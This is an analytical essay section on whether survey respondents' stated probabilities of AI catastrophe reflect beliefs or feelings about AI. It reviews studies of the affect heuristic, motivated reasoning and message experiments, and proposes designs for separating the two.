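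## Whether attitudes to AI's benefits shape the probabilities people report

The probability of catastrophe (p) that a person reports in a joint survey may reflect what they want out of AI, although the survey treats it as a separate belief about the world. Suppose Ana reports a p of 0.1%. If she reached that number by thinking about how AI systems fail, good evidence of danger should raise it. But if she gave a low number to express that she likes AI, the evidence might not change her answer, and the survey would have counted a preference as a belief. If most people answer like this, an apparent disagreement about danger is mostly a disagreement about whether AI is a good thing, and asking for probabilities doesn't separate beliefs from preferences.

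### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

People who consider an activity risky tend to see little benefit in it. Actual risks and benefits might instead rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things still in use are mostly useful. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, found that the inverse pattern in people's judgments was robust and was linked to their overall opinion of the technology. People who liked something tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high.

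*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people use affect, a good or bad feeling about something, as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, for judging its risks and benefits. Someone who finds it hard to work out how risky nuclear power is can instead ask themselves how they feel about it, and they can use the same feeling to judge its benefits.

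In the first of two experiments, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and alcohol. About half of them had only five seconds per item, which should have made them rely more on their feelings. The correlation between people's risk and benefit ratings for an item averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the figures for single items are unreliable, but the averages suggest that people who take their time judge risk and benefit largely independently.

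In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each technology and rated it again. After a passage about nuclear power's good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't discuss benefits.

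The passages changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and stayed the same in 31%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the US and UK and found the same pattern, except that passages playing down a technology's benefits did not make it seem riskier. If this carries over to AI, news of a medical breakthrough could make AI seem safer, but news that AI had disappointed investors might not make it seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither study proves that feelings cause the pattern. People might, for example, weigh risks against benefits and report the net result when asked about either.

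Both experiments asked people how risky a technology is rather than how likely a particular disaster is. Their ratings therefore mix likelihood with severity, as poll answers about "concern" do. The results cast more doubt on those polls than on surveys that ask for the percentage chance of a defined event.

### Risk and benefit ratings of AI

The August 2025 version of *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* measures this relation for AI. It compares 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments. The table shows how people's average ratings correlate.

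| Ratings compared | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Risk and overall value | −0.75 | −0.42 |
| Likelihood and overall value | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The first row fits the affect heuristic and suggests that experts' judgments of risk and benefit are less closely linked than the public's. If liking AI makes people see less danger and more benefit, it lowers p and raises the tolerance threshold (p*). That would produce the negative correlation between p and p* that increased the thresholds' share in the variance calculation.

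The 0.04 in the last row could hide a link between the public's expectations and their preferences, because it relies on an average across 71 developments that include both "AI will improve our health" and "AI will destroy humanity". An enthusiast might think the first more likely than other people do and the second less likely, and the two would cancel out in the average. A better test would compare people's overall opinion of AI with how likely they think it is to destroy humanity. The data are public, and about 230 members of the public should have rated that item, which is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2.

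Even a strong negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit wouldn't prove that feelings cause it. Someone who thinks AI companies are competent has good reason to expect both useful products and few disasters. Other beliefs could produce a positive correlation. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to expect more benefit and more harm, like the AI researchers who gave weight to both very good and very bad outcomes. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* found that people who saw more risk in medical AI had a more positive attitude to it. The paper cautiously suggests that they may have recognised the risks and still considered the benefits worth having, as Ben does.

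### Beliefs people want to hold

Preferences can also affect beliefs through motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence more favourably when it supports a conclusion that suits them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same file from a lawsuit over a road accident, assigned them to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and asked them to predict the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. The gap was much smaller when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file. An engineer who reads about AI risk after joining an AI company might likewise find the arguments less convincing than one who reads about it before choosing a job.

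Fear of a catastrophe could also make people report a lower p. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death by minimising or rejecting them, which would make many people dismiss warnings about extinction. They base this on earlier research about death and don't test it on beliefs about AI. If they are right, some of the people who dread extinction most will report a very low p, and survey researchers will mistake them for optimists. The affect heuristic predicts the opposite, that people who dread AI will report a high p. So researchers can't correct for feelings by adjusting everyone's p in the same direction.

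The legal scholar Dan Kahan studies a related effect called cultural cognition, in which people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. Kahan and colleagues tested it in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), when few Americans knew much about nanotechnology. Participants who received almost no information had similar views whatever their cultural outlook. Among those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, people with individualist, hierarchical values became more favourable and people with egalitarian, communitarian values became less so.

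A message about AI could divide people in the same way. Suppose everyone starts with a p of 5%, and after reading the same report, half raise it to 8% and half lower it to 2%. The average is still 5%, so a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that the report had no effect. Researchers should therefore record people's values before they read it and show the changes separately for each values group.

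### Experiments that try to change p

Researchers can test whether people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe influence their support for AI by trying to change those estimates. They warn a randomly chosen half of the participants about AI's dangers, then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is and how fast AI should develop. If the warned group gives higher probabilities and favors slower development, beliefs about danger probably have some influence on support. Participants' existing liking for AI can't explain the difference, because the warning was assigned at random.

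The largest such study of AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but the evidence for it was weak after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

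Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given harm, so someone could give a high rating to a disaster that AI could cause but probably won't. They saw this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and about its impact. They also measured support for a petition and for AI policies. But the main text of the article doesn't report whether the warnings changed the rated likelihood of existential harm or support for any policy, so it doesn't show whether people's willingness to accept the risk depends on how likely they think catastrophe is. Anyone could check this in the public data, since the second experiment recorded likelihood, benefits and policy support for 3,000 people.

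*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured p and a policy attitude in the same people. In March 2026, 89 people answered identical questions before and after an event at Harvard. At the event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, and a moderator raised counterarguments. The median p for extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80% (midpoints 50% and 70%). The mean rose by only about 6 points, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

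Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two people. Only six people had not already agreed, so it could not have risen much more. Strong agreement, which started lower, rose from 73% to 85%. Even so, agreement with the statement is a poor measure of tolerance, for the same reason that support for safety research is. Before the event, at least 36% of the audience agreed with the statement while putting the risk below 40%.

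We also can't be sure that the arguments caused the changes. The attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk after the talk. The paper reports that people whose p rose also tended to become more confident, but not whether those people also came to see AI risk as a higher priority.

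*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or, in the control group, no article. They then rated the level and likelihood of the risk and their support for two policies. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one raised it the least. The frightening article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause, as we would expect if support depends on p.

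All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, but not in this order. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, which described promising ways to reduce the risk, although chance could explain the differences between the articles. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, but the result suggests that a message can change support for a policy without changing p much.

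In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 US respondents sets of four messages about AI and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. This kind of test only compares messages with each other, so even the lowest-ranked could have some effect. The test measured neither p nor support for a policy, so it can't show whether people thought extinction unlikely, or believed in the danger but saw no point in signing a petition about it.

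### What else a message can change

To use such experiments to measure how strongly p affects tolerance, a researcher has to assume that the message changes tolerance only through p, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction. The affect heuristic gives a reason to doubt it, because a warning about a technology's risks can also make people think less of its benefits.

Suppose a respondent, Lena, has a p of 3% and a threshold of 8%, so she supports going ahead. A warning raises her p to 5%, which is still below her threshold. But it also halves the benefit she expects from AI, which lowers her threshold to 4.2%, so she changes her mind. A researcher who assumes that only her p changed will conclude that her original threshold was between 3% and 5%, and will wrongly predict that she would have opposed going ahead at a p of 5% even if she still expected the full benefits.

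Messages that don't mention catastrophe can also change policy views. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans and found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. A warning that damaged people's view of AI's benefits could plausibly increase support for regulation, even if nobody believed its claims about extinction.

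A message can also make a risk feel closer without making it seem more likely. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, one on science funding and one on cyberattacks on satellites, in which people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Writing their own story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by nearly the same amount on both topics (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But policy attitudes moved by 0.16 on science funding and 0.54 on satellites, so the feeling of closeness can't fully explain the change in attitudes.

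Researchers can relax the assumption by measuring perceived benefits as well, and by using a second message that mainly changes those. In an invented experiment, a warning raises average p by 4 percentage points, lowers the average benefit rating by 1 point and lowers support for fast AI by 6 points. A researcher who ignores benefits would conclude that each point of p costs 1.5 points of support. A different message, about AI in medicine, lowers p by 1 point, raises the benefit rating by 1 point and raises support by 3 points. If x is the change in support for each point of p and y is the change for each point of benefit, then

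4x − y = −6 and −x + y = 3.

Adding the two equations gives 3x = −3, so x is −1 and y is 2. Each one-point increase in p therefore lowers support by 1 point, and a third of the warning's total effect came from lower expected benefits. The calculation assumes that neither message changed anything else that affects support, such as trust in regulators. To account for each additional influence, researchers would need to measure it and add another message that changes the influences in a different proportion.

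### Who would respond to evidence

Even if researchers can't fully separate beliefs from preferences, they can still find out who would change their mind in response to evidence. A government deciding whether to publish AI safety test results may care more about that than about what a person's original p expressed. The table shows the four ways a supporter of fast AI could react to a credible warning and how to interpret each.

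| | Support falls | Support does not change |
|---|---|---|
| p rises | Evidence of danger may change this person's position | The person accepts the higher risk, or their position never depended on p |
| p does not rise | The warning worked in some other way | The warning did not persuade them |

These are interpretations of a single reaction, and a person's answers also vary by chance. A comparison group that receives no warning would show how many people change their answers anyway.

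Someone who ignores one warning may still respond to other evidence. At the Harvard event, 9 of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their p, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The experts had probably heard most of the arguments before and had little reason to change their estimates, though they may also have been stubborn. A fairer test for them would use new evidence, such as the results of an experiment they hadn't seen.

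In a stronger test, researchers would take people who like AI and randomly give half of them a study suggesting that AI is more dangerous than they thought, and the other half a study suggesting that it is safer. If both groups move their p by similar amounts in the direction of the evidence, they are treating p as a belief. If only the reassuring study has an effect, their p partly reflects what they want to be true. The researchers would first have to check that people with no strong opinion of AI find the two studies equally convincing, and leave out anyone whose p is too close to zero to fall much.
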